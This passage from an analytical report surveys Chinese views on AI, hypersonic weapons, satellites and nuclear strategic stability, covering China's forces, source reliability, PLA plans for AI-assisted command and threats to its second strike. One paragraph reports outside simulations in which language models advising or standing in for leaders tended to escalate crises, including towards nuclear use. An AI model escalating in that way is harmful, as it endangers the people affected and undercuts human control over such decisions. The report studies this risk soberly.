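# Chinese analysts' views on AI, emerging technologies and strategic stability

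## Strategic stability, China's nuclear forces, and who speaks for China

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons. For about a decade, officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), Chinese scholars and Chinese officials have written about how combining artificial intelligence (AI) with hypersonic missiles, satellites, cyber operations and nuclear forces affects that stability. Some expect "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), the PLA's term for warfare shaped by AI and autonomous systems, and want China to master it. Some fear that the new technology will let the United States destroy China's nuclear weapons before China can retaliate, while others think the technology does not yet justify this fear.

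### The terms

*Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security* (Niu 2025) adopts the classic definition of strategic stability, which combines crisis stability (neither state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis) with arms-race stability (neither has an incentive to start an arms race). Many strategists also speak of first-strike stability, which depends only on the weapons and is weaker the more a side would gain by firing first instead of waiting. Missiles with several independently aimed warheads weaken it. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that one such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so leaders who expect an attack come under pressure to fire first. Crisis stability also depends on people, since a leader may panic or misread an exercise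 even when the weapons make waiting the better choice.

A country is normally not tempted to strike first if its adversary has a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. China has long hidden missile launchers in tunnels across its mountains. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), even a large nuclear power could not destroy all of them. China relies on its second-strike capability more than most nuclear powers do, because it has declared since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. If it keeps to this no-first-use policy, it can use its arsenal only to retaliate.

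Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike after detecting an attack but before the first warhead explodes. It saves missiles in fixed silos from destruction, but leaders have only minutes to decide and must trust their sensors. It can also conflict with China's no-first-use pledge, which arguably holds if the enemy has fired first, but not if the alarm is false and China's launch starts the nuclear war.

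Those sensors are part of a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a launch. In China, the chain of command begins with the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites an American study that concluded a launch order would most likely pass from the Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns.

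Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear systems, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. The standard Chinese example is the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry either kind of warhead. If an American commander bombed DF-26 launchers to protect ships from conventional attack, Beijing could conclude that Washington had begun to destroy its nuclear forces, because some of those launchers may have a nuclear role. A country with a DF-26 flying towards it also cannot tell whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional.

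The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang has described how these conditions could lead to an unintended nuclear war, and Niu summarises his three routes. In the first, the DF-26 case, American strikes on entangled weapons persuade Beijing that it must use its nuclear forces or lose them. The second involves failures in NC3. If China feared losing its command links, it might authorise regional commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, and a commander might then act on bad information. Under launch on warning, a false alert could also trigger a launch. In the third, China worries that the United States could destroy most of its arsenal, so it raises its alert level and moves its forces to signal resolve, but Washington mistakes this for preparation to attack and strikes.

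### What Chinese authors mean by "strategic stability"

Chinese experts do not always use "strategic stability" in the sense above. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese arms control specialist divides them into a holistic and a reductionist school. Holistic writers, led by Men Honghua of Tongji University, mean the overall steadiness of relations between states, to which nuclear weapons are one contributor among many. This usage is widespread among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners. Reductionists use the term narrowly, to mean low incentives for nuclear attack and arms racing. They include technical experts, among them the specialist, and military scholars such as Lu Yin. They have less academic influence but are often the ones who attend nuclear dialogues.

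Official language tends to use "strategic stability" in the broad sense. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, lists threats to "global strategic stability" that include the nuclear policy of an unnamed "certain country", advances in missile defence, and military uses of outer space, cyberspace and AI. It criticises the conduct of the United States where an American reader might expect a statement about first-strike incentives.

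Even reductionists disagree with many Americans about what stability requires. They do not demand equal arsenals. The Brookings essayist argues that "asymmetric strategic stability" is possible if the United States accepts China's ability to retaliate and stops trying to negate it. Some Americans accept China's ability to retaliate, but others refuse to accept vulnerability, partly because they fear that a China safe from nuclear attack would feel freer to use conventional force.

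According to Niu, Beijing prefers to discuss the "root cause" of nuclear risk, while Washington prefers to discuss how to manage specific dangerous situations. Some Chinese experts compare the American approach to giving the United States a seat belt so that it can drive more recklessly. This concern explains much of China's reluctance over hotlines and incident rules, but the argument is weaker than these experts suppose, because a clash would hurt both countries regardless of which one had acted recklessly.

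### China's nuclear forces

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them meant for missiles that could not reach the American mainland (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*). Kristensen and Korda put the total at about 620 in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and assign the warheads roughly as follows:

| Force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in the three new silo fields (DF-31B) | 320 | 150 |
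| Road-mobile intercontinental missiles (DF-31A/AG and DF-41) | 132 | 188 |
| Older silo-based intercontinental missiles (DF-5 family) | 23 | 71 |
| DF-26 intermediate-range missiles, about a third with a nuclear role | 300 | 100 |
| Submarine-launched missiles (JL-3, on six submarines) | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers (H-6N) | 20 | 20 |
| Other stored warheads | – | 19 |
| Total | 867 | 620 |

By this count China has 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the United States has 400. But the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, six times as many as China, and another 1,342 retired ones awaiting dismantling. Kristensen and Korda estimate an even wider gap in warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces, with 1,770 for the United States and perhaps 34 for China. China stores the rest of its warheads apart from their launchers.

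The silo entry is the largest new item in the table and one of the least certain. China has built the silo fields in three northern deserts since 2020, and the US Defense Department judged in 2025 that more than 100 of the silos held missiles. No public evidence shows that those missiles carry nuclear warheads. Kristensen and colleagues say they cannot reproduce the Pentagon's figure of over 600 warheads from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the silos. They also warn of an echo chamber in which governments and private researchers build on each other's estimates. Their survey has the same two lead authors as SIPRI's chapter, so agreement between the two publications is not independent confirmation. The figure of 620 is the best available and probably close to correct, but it rests partly on US intelligence that outsiders cannot inspect.

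Forecasts deserve more caution. The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was still in the low 200s. This time the silos are visible from space, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that existing stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium could be enough for about 1,000 warheads, but they see no evidence that China is heading for parity. Even the Pentagon's earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035 would be less than half the current American stockpile.

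Zhang, who works from Chinese-language sources, attributes the growth of China's nuclear forces to a change in its main adversary. China sized its 1980s force to hit Soviet cities and stopped building once it could. After 2011, its leaders came to see the United States as the chief threat, and during the military reforms of 2015–16 they set the size of a new force that could survive an American attack. The government says it keeps its capabilities at "the minimum level required for national security", but it has never said how large that is.

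Sensors are the part of the build-up most directly relevant to AI, because they inform the decision to launch. Kristensen and Korda cite Pentagon assessments that China has at least three early-warning satellites, which can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the alert. Russia and the United States likewise require detection by two independent methods before authorising a retaliatory launch.

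China is acquiring the means to launch on warning, but no public document shows whether its leaders have decided to do so. Chinese experts at an unofficial meeting in Shanghai in March 2024 thought China less likely to adopt launch on warning than before. Niu reports their reasoning that only a country with a very small arsenal needs to launch in a hurry, and China's is no longer very small. This reasoning is sound for mobile missiles and submarines but weaker for the 320 fixed silos, which gain more than any other weapon from a quick launch. The Pentagon says that China is making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike", its name for launching before enemy warheads detonate. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* cites the same Pentagon report as saying that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024.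 China's State Council Information Office lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities that China is improving. China still officially describes its peacetime posture as a "moderate" level of alert.

### Whose words count

Chinese writing on these subjects ranges from statements by the head of state to articles by junior academics. These sources do not carry equal weight, but foreign commentators often quote them side by side as "China's view".

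White papers and leaders' statements, such as the November 2024 statement by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden on nuclear weapons and human control, carry the most weight because they commit the government to wording that other governments can hold it to. The white paper of November 2025 is China's first on arms control since 2005, and *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (Arms Control Association, 2025) calls it the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years. But it is poor evidence about hardware because it contains no warhead count, and it offers only a limited glimpse of the reasons for the build-up. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks fuller disclosure was never likely. The Brookings essayist recalls that China once protected its small arsenal by "quantitative ambiguity", leaving an attacker unsure how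 many weapons it had to destroy. The government now argues that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers.

The PLA's own publications come below these. *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook, shows what the PLA teaches its officers about deterrence. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute has translated the 2020 edition. The book covers broad doctrine rather than war plans, and Saalman finds few concrete details on NC3 in it. The *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, is useful for learning about training and what the leadership wants soldiers to hear. In 2021 it ran an article with a headline about whether a unit had won if it launched its missile but its whole crew was "killed". Kristensen and Korda cite the article in their account of drills in which crews try to fire before enemy missiles reach them.

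Researchers at military institutions such as the National University of Defence Technology and the Academy of Military Science write under their own names. They are closer to the weapons than civilians are, but an officer's journal article is an argument, and sometimes a bid for attention or funds. Civilian centres have less access and more freedom to speculate. The best known in this field are the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, Fudan University, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Their work is easy to misquote. For example, a 2018 CISS report, which Saalman describes, argued both that better AI reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other and that it could weaken retaliation by exposing mobile missile launchers, so a reader could cite it for either side.

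Most people outside China know this literature through foreign-based researchers who select and translate it. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, print the Chinese text beside their English so that others can check the translation. This matters because translations can obscure key terms. They point out that China's 2015 defence white paper already contained the word for "intelligentized" (智能化), but the official English version translated it as "smart", so anyone searching the English for the concept would have missed it.

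A harder problem is that many Chinese papers are partly about America. Saalman notes that Chinese academic analyses draw on Western writing, particularly from the United States, and discuss American systems prominently. A Chinese engineer who describes an AI that finds missile launchers may be writing about a US programme that China fears, a capability that China wants, or an article the engineer has read. Su and Yuan quote a passage on AI in the nuclear field, written by two PLA analysts, that draws on a 2019 article by James Johnson in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The passage shows at least that PLA analysts found Johnson's categories worth repeating, but to a reader who did not know its source, it would look like direct evidence of PLA thinking.

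Analysts' silence is also hard to interpret. In the early 2000s, Chinese scholars openly debated whether China should expand its arsenal in response to American missile defence, and Shi Yinhong, then at a PLA academy, urged restraint. Niu writes that as the 2020s approached, only arguments for more weapons could be heard. The advocates of restraint may have changed their minds as relations with Washington worsened, or they may have judged it unwise to publish.

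Open sources are thinnest on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where AI would matter most. The government says that command is "highly centralized" and that strict rules prevent unauthorised or accidental launch. Wu Riqiang likewise describes a system that prioritises preventing mistaken launches over guaranteeing that a launch order gets through. Beyond that, Saalman finds that most accounts of its structure, in China and elsewhere, rely on secondary sources. Chinese articles on AI in nuclear command therefore give a good indication of which ideas are circulating, but they are weak evidence of what the Central Military Commission has installed.

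## The case for AI in China's forces, and how far it reaches into nuclear command

PLA writers treat intelligentized warfare as the third stage of a longer modernisation, which Xi Jinping summed up in 2020 as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain how each stage leads to the next. Mechanization gives the PLA enough modern ships, aircraft and missiles. Informatization links these weapons and turns what they sense into more data than staff officers can read. Intelligentization therefore uses AI to sort the data, speed up decisions and control some of the weapons directly.

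The PLA aims to accelerate all three processes together by its centenary in 2027, complete most of its modernisation by 2035 and become a "world-class" military by mid-century. The 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* added intelligentization to the strategy that officers study. At the Communist Party congress of October 2022, Xi called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces". The navy's newspaper ran a series explaining the idea, including Zhang Long's *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the PLA has not released official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war and deliberately keeps its definitions vague. Most of the detail comes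 from articles by officers and military scholars.

Many Chinese analysts hope that AI will let China overtake the United States. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defence Technology, writes of opening a "new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, examines all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily* published in 2023, 132 of which dealt with AI. A recurring idea is that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. On this view, American advantages belong to the present form of war and will matter less once China has designed the next one. One argument is that the problems of conventional warfare are like the horse manure that covered London's streets around 1900, which stopped being a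 problem when cars replaced carriages. A new technology can make an old problem irrelevant, but the comparison gives no reason to expect China to master AI first. The United States is pursuing the same technology, and its companies still have the most advanced models.

### How AI would speed up command

Much of this literature uses a model from US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster forces its opponent to respond to a situation that has already changed. Wang and colleagues found Chinese research on AI for each step.

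To observe, programs search radar, sonar and camera data for targets and recognise enemy jamming. To orient, they classify what they find, combine data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace into one picture, and estimate the enemy's intent, such as whether a drone is a scout, an attacker or a decoy. To decide, they compare the available weapons and propose a plan. Two officers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theatre Command describe an "order-dispatch" system that works somewhat like a delivery app. Commanders list targets without choosing the weapons, and the software works out which launchers, aircraft or ships can best hit each target and assigns the tasks. To act, the PLA wants to use swarms of cheap drones that divide targets among themselves. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one operator could control more than 200 drones in tests.

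The RAND review covers more than 100 articles from 16 journals and news media, published from January 2024 to July 2025, although the researchers could obtain only abstracts for some. They found many reports of PLA units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up the decision cycle, with no reported results. They judged that the AI of late 2025 was better suited to observing and orienting than to deciding and acting, because the later steps require a reliable model of how the world will respond. General-purpose models have improved a good deal since then.

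For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the relevant documents, then read a large subset themselves. One request sought a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over more than 200 miles. Others asked for software to identify submarines from sonar data, or to predict political tension and unrest from news and social media. Most budgets were small, and contractors often had only three to six months, so the PLA was probably experimenting. The requests do not show whether the products worked or entered service. They are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation.

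PLA theorists write more about command than about unmanned weapons. In Takagi's count, 40 articles discussed military decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 operations to influence what people think, and 10 battlefield awareness. Some authors expect AI to take over command in three phases. At first it would only advise, for instance by finding past battles that resemble the present one. Then it would draft whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. Finally it would direct the process from planning through combat. To argue that AI could outdo human commanders, some point to AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games and beat an earlier program that had learned from them. But a program can play millions of realistic games of Go against itself because the rules are fixed, and no one can write down the rules of a war in the same way.

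Other PLA writers want people to stay in charge. A *PLA Daily* article of 31 December 2024 argued that AI lacks self-awareness and should support commanders, "enhancing rather than replacing human agency" (covered in The Star, *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, 2025). Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that a model cannot take responsibility for what it does, so its users must understand its limits and establish who is accountable.

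The PLA also has reason to automate staff work because it distrusts its own officers. It has long complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or deal with surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this distrust makes decision-support software especially attractive. But an officer who cannot judge a situation alone is unlikely to notice when the software's assessment is wrong.

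### The PLA's own doubts

PLA authors discuss the limits of AI at length, and their most basic complaint is about data. Machine learning usually needs many labelled examples, and China has not fought a war since 1979. Reconnaissance and intercepted communications supply plenty of data, but nobody has labelled them, and enemy camouflage and deception make some of them false. Underwater data are especially scarce. Researchers suggest collecting more data in exercises, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that can learn from few examples. Generating artificial data is the cheapest of these remedies but also the riskiest, because a model trained in a simulator learns the assumptions that the simulator's designers made about the enemy.

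Several authors worry that commanders will trust systems they do not understand. They warn of "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the options the software has selected, and of errors so unlike human ones that no operator would think to look for them. Two authors quoted by Wang and colleagues predict that AI will "change the nature of the fog of war" rather than remove it. Others fear backdoors in the software or attacks on the computing centres and power plants it depends on. PLA personnel also lack the skills to use AI well. One proposal is to send them temporarily to large civilian construction projects to practise using it.

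The two reviews differ on whether the PLA worries about escalation. Takagi found *PLA Daily* articles warning that unmanned weapons could escape control or make an unintended first strike more likely, and that combat could move too fast for political leaders to contain. In their RAND review, Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation. This is probably because Takagi studied essays on military theory, while Wang and colleagues relied heavily on technical journals. Researchers in those journals write about recognising targets and planning flight paths, and have little reason to discuss crises. Wang and colleagues add that PLA researchers may discuss escalation only in classified journals, or may leave it to civilians.

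### For and against AI in nuclear command

Few of the proposals above concern nuclear weapons. The main proposal in the Chinese debate on AI in China's own NC3 is to use AI to process early warnings. Alex Lewis Richter surveys this debate in an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

Analysts in China's *Journal of Intelligence* argued in 2021 that information about an adversary's actions could overwhelm commanders in a crisis. They said AI could draft options for leaders and separate false warnings from real ones by screening incoming data, which would leave leaders more time to respond. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University, whose 2022 article Saalman describes, likewise expects AI to make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. He adds that it could help check nuclear arsenals under arms control agreements.

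An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and the first satellite alert takes several of those minutes. AI could shorten the time between that alert and a confirmed warning, which would give leaders longer to think or to telephone Washington.

The main objection is that AI may be least reliable at this task. Richter cites a Chinese observer who points out that good training data are scarce in the nuclear field. No country has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so a model would have to learn from tests and simulations. As a rough illustration, suppose a system examines 1,000 suspicious signals a year and wrongly labels one in 10,000 of them an attack. It would raise a false alarm about once every ten years. Real nuclear attacks have been much rarer than that, so any given alarm would probably be false, even from a system this accurate.

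Requiring a second sensor to confirm the alarm reduces this danger, as long as the two sensors fail independently. If one model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw in the model could make both appear to show an attack. Using a separate model for each sensor would therefore be safer than using one model for both.

An enemy could also cause errors deliberately. A 2021 *PLA Daily* article said that an adversary who knew how a model weighed evidence could mislead it by revealing some information and hiding the rest. Other analysts warned that year that someone could fake video or audio of a country's leaders and let a foreign intelligence service find it. In a crisis, a forged order to prepare missiles could seem to confirm a false alarm.

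Saalman cites several Chinese authors, including Yang Zhirui (2024), on the opacity of AI in weapon systems. Lu Chuanying, former head of a Chinese centre on cyberspace governance, argues that leaders may doubt the decisions of an opaque nuclear control system in an emergency. They could then use the minutes AI had saved to argue over whether to believe it. Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies went further in April 2025, arguing that putting AI into NC3 would raise the risk of nuclear escalation in several ways.

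Saalman cites simulations run outside China in which language models advised or stood in for leaders. The models tended to escalate in fast, high-pressure crises, with nuclear use among the possible results. One explanation is that the texts from which models learn describe how conflicts escalate more often than how they calm down. The simulations have limited bearing on the Chinese proposals because they provide little evidence about software that sorts radar signals. They do count against using language models to draft nuclear options, since a leader with ten minutes to decide may simply choose from the list.

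### No first use and the pressure of time

China's no-first-use policy seems to remove the need for such speed. A country that will only retaliate, and whose missiles can survive an attack, can wait until the first warheads explode instead of deciding within minutes whether an alarm is real, so it gains little from faster analysis. This argument holds for missiles hidden in mountain tunnels.

It depends, however, on China's willingness to absorb an attack before responding, and the US Defense Department believes that China is giving itself the option to launch on warning. In his analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Richter concludes that this gives Beijing a stronger incentive to use AI to process data from its sensors. He is probably right, given how much of the new force sits in fixed silos.

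AI would be most tempting under a policy of launch on warning, but that policy also makes errors more serious. If China plans to wait until it has been hit before retaliating, a false alarm may cause it to raise its alert level and move its launchers, which is dangerous but reversible. Under launch on warning, a false alarm could lead to a launch, which is irreversible.

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not solve this problem. In 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but leaders could honour that statement while relying on AI for warning of an attack.

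China may never adopt launch on warning, so the no-first-use argument still applies to much of its force, but the argument weakens as China loads missiles into its silos and improves its sensors.

### AI in actual systems

Saalman searched contracts, company material, technical papers and news reports for evidence of AI in China's nuclear and nuclear-related systems. Her strongest examples concern surveillance and office work. In 2022 China reportedly equipped Jilin-1, a commercial observation satellite, with AI that identified small objects with 95 per cent precision, and another AI-equipped satellite tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The PLA uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for non-combat support. Military researchers have also connected an experimental AI to two commercial chatbots to teach it about unpredictable human enemies.

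The links to nuclear forces are less direct. In November 2020 the PLA reportedly ordered an AI-based "early warning platform", but it warns of cyber threats, not missiles. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear warheads, has published work that uses neural networks to image particles and simulate debris clouds. Such work could help weapons designers, but physicists elsewhere use similar methods for other purposes. Most of the contracts Saalman lists come from a single earlier CSET study and date from 2020, so they show what the PLA was ordering six years ago.

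For the weapons themselves, she mostly infers the use of AI from what it could do. The DF-26 missile "would" benefit from pattern recognition when attacking moving ships, the H-6N and H-20 bombers "may" have automated decision aids, and the CJ-10 cruise missile "potentially" uses AI for targeting. The survey's summary states that China "has integrated" these functions, but the chapter's evidence does not support that wording. The Chinese discussions of AI that she found do not mention China's submarine-launched missiles.

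On nuclear command, control and communications, Saalman writes only that AI would "ostensibly" help China's missile forces to sift data and communicate faster. She gives no documented example of AI in the missile-warning network or in the chain that carries a launch order. China is secretive about both, so it could have installed AI there unnoticed.

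## Whether AI, hypersonic weapons and satellites threaten China's ability to retaliate

China's deterrent depends on its own command system and on what the United States can do to Chinese missiles with the help of AI. Most Chinese analysts who have written on the subject think that American AI weakens China's second-strike capability. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025), Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argue that American AI could provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike and set off an arms race.

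Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng made a similar case in CISS's *Uncertainties*, the 2018 report described earlier. According to Saalman's summary, they argued that AI could undermine stability by making China's ability to retaliate less credible, even without removing it, because leaders who doubt that their missiles will survive come under pressure to fire first or to build more dangerous weapons.

### How AI could weaken a second strike

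China moves and hides its mobile missile launchers so that no attacker can be sure of destroying them all. Li Xiang, a contributor to Saalman's collection *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), calls this "first-strike uncertainty". But launchers are heavy and need suitable roads, and their crews have habits. Li fears that software trained on satellite images could learn where launchers deploy, which routes they take and where they fire from. China would then have to keep its nuclear weapons on higher alert, and both sides would be more inclined to strike first.

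Li's main evidence is a 2017 experiment in which researchers at the University of Missouri trained a program on 2,200 satellite images of air-defence missile sites, then had it search for such sites in China. It finished in 42 minutes with about 90 per cent accuracy, while a person would have needed nearly 60 hours. But air-defence sites have a recognisable layout, and the program struggled with camouflage. A nuclear launcher inside a tunnel is much harder to find. Ding and Jiang add that American stealth drones can secretly drop sensors, and that software combines the sensors' data into a constantly updated map of missile bases and patrol patterns. Their source is an American article from 2015, so the idea predates recent advances in AI.

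AI could pick out a submarine's faint sound from background noise, and underwater drones could then follow the submarine. The Jamestown Foundation analysis describes Chinese proposals to station cheap drones at the narrow passages that submarines must use to reach their patrol areas. The United States could do the same to China, which has only six missile submarines. Li also sees one benefit, because a navy that can tell missile submarines from ordinary ones is less likely to sink a nuclear-armed boat by mistake.

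The attacker must then destroy what it has found, and may not need nuclear weapons to do so. Zhang Yan of China's National Defence University has warned that precise long-range conventional weapons could threaten nuclear forces. A 2021 article in the *PLA Daily* described drone swarms that get through layered air defences and destroy launchers, radars and command posts, giving the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". A president might order a conventional attack more readily than a nuclear one. Such an attack would also present Beijing with a dilemma, because responding with nuclear weapons would mean using them first.

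Missile defence is meant to intercept the missiles that survive a first strike. Li expects AI to make it better at telling real warheads from decoys, calculating a missile's path and assessing whether an interceptor has destroyed it. Ding and Jiang point out that the US Missile Defense Agency is applying machine learning to tracking and target discrimination. Their example of a working system is Pathfinder, which analyses data from North American warning sensors. It has shown that it can track small drones, but distinguishing a warhead from decoys in space is a different and harder task.

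Cyberattacks could prevent China from launching its surviving missiles. Chinese analysts expect AI to find unknown flaws in software and to rewrite malicious code so that defenders do not recognise it. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2025) connects this fear to the American "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to disable enemy missiles before launch, either by electronic attack or by cutting their command links. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center since 2022. Communication networks depend on accurate time, so such an attack could have wide effects.

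AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws. Analysts writing in China's *Journal of Intelligence* recommend spare communication links and a network layout that outsiders cannot easily map. The danger in a crisis is that neither side knows who is ahead. Analysts at the National University of Defence Technology warn that a sudden attack on nuclear systems could increase the pressure to use them, because a government would have little time to identify the attacker.

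Faster American operations would shorten that time further. Ding and Jiang cite a team at Carnegie Mellon University that used AI, satellites and existing networks to cut the time needed for a decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They expect commanders under such pressure to approve whatever the software recommends. They give the example of Lavender, which Israel used to choose targets in Gaza and whose operators said they did little more than approve its choices. Chen and Zhu describe the resulting dilemma as attacking too early or losing the war.

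### How the losses add up

A hypothetical example shows why small improvements worry Chinese planners. Suppose China has 200 warheads ready for retaliation. If a first strike destroys half, 100 remain. If missile defences then stop a fifth of those, 80 get through. The number that get through is the original force multiplied by the share that survives the strike and the share that escapes interception.

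| Share destroyed on the ground | Share of the rest intercepted | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 80 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 90% | 20% | 16 |
| 90% | 50% | 10 |

In this example, better reconnaissance reduces retaliation more than better interception does, and the two together cut it to an eighth of its original size. If a cyberattack also kept the launch order from a quarter of the surviving forces, the 80 in the first row would fall to 60. A larger arsenal would increase retaliation. With 600 warheads, even the worst row would leave 30.

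Whether ten warheads are enough to deter is a political judgement. Ten nuclear explosions over American cities would be the worst catastrophe in the country's history, and no president could rule out more than ten. But Chinese planners cannot know how an American president would weigh that risk, and expecting less retaliation makes risking a first strike more thinkable.

### Starlink, Golden Dome and satellites with two jobs

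Satellites affect several of these factors because they find targets, carry orders and guide interceptors. In November 2025, the Chinese government published its first arms control white paper with a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI. The government said these fields and missile defence were changing the balance between attack and defence, and it opposed "the use of commercial satellites to intervene in armed conflicts" abroad.

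The government was plainly thinking of Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet network, which has served Ukraine during its war with Russia. Jiang explains the Chinese complaints. Starlink plans to have 40,000 satellites, while he puts China's total at under 1,000. A network that large is hard to disable, so it makes American communications more resilient. SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, can decide whether a country at war has service. China has also complained to the United Nations that Starlink satellites came too close to its space station.

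Jiang's greatest concern is that Starlink could become part of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence system. He suggests Starlink satellites could carry interceptors, lasers, microwave weapons or jammers. Jamming leaves no debris and the attacker can switch it off, so a government might use it to test an opponent in a crisis, and the victim might not know who was responsible. Jiang offers no evidence that any Starlink satellite carries such weapons. Fear of interceptors in orbit is better founded than fear of Starlink itself, because the United States openly plans them for Golden Dome. They could attack missiles shortly after launch, before the missiles release their warheads and decoys. However, satellites in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, so only a small part of the fleet would be over China at any moment, and the United States would need a great many.

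Satellites shared by civilian and military users create a separate danger. If one network carries ordinary internet traffic, battlefield messages and nuclear orders, an attack meant to stop the battlefield messages could look like an attack on nuclear command. Jiang points out that satellite internet links space and cyberspace, so an attacker could reach nuclear command through a ground station. China therefore has a reason to keep its own nuclear communications off shared satellites, whatever the United States does with Starlink.

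### Hypersonic weapons

A hypersonic glide vehicle carries a warhead and, after a rocket releases it, manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Chinese analysts first became interested in such weapons because of Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American programme for hitting distant targets quickly without nuclear warheads. Saalman finds a persistent Chinese concern that such weapons could destroy China's command system and even its arsenal.

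Missile speed matters most against mobile launchers. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs over an hour to reach a launcher 1,000 kilometres away. In that time, a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could move about 55 kilometres from where it was seen. A glide vehicle at roughly five times the speed of sound needs about ten minutes, enough for the launcher to move only about eight kilometres. Faster missiles and earlier detection by AI therefore make each other more useful.

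China is developing the same technology. Saalman reviewed more than 300 Chinese technical articles on hypersonic vehicles and AI, many of them by engineers at military institutes. Much of this work is about controlling the vehicles. An ordinary autopilot relies on equations that predict how a vehicle will respond to its controls, but at hypersonic speeds the response changes rapidly and engineers have little flight data. Some researchers propose using neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to estimate the error in the equations during flight and correct for it. Others study groups of vehicles that coordinate their approach, or use search methods modelled on bee colonies to estimate how a vehicle is behaving.

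Ten years earlier, Chinese articles had concentrated on defending against glide vehicles. In Saalman's sample, only one article focused explicitly on interception, while the great majority were about getting through missile defences. She reads this as a shift towards attack. But a country that expects to retaliate after a first strike also needs missiles that can get past defences, so the papers fit a retaliatory strategy just as well. Articles on control theory also do not show that any Chinese missile in service uses a neural network.

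As with the DF-26, the other side cannot see whether a glide vehicle carries a nuclear or conventional warhead. Saalman places China between Russia, which emphasises nuclear warheads for such weapons, and the United States, which emphasises conventional ones. Chinese state media presented the DF-17, China's best-known glide missile, as a conventional weapon at the 2019 military parade, yet Ding and Jiang discuss it among platforms that could carry nuclear weapons and strengthen China's second strike. Because a DF-17 manoeuvres, an American commander who saw one in flight would not know its exact target either. Better AI could help predict the target but not identify the warhead.

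### The case that the danger is overstated

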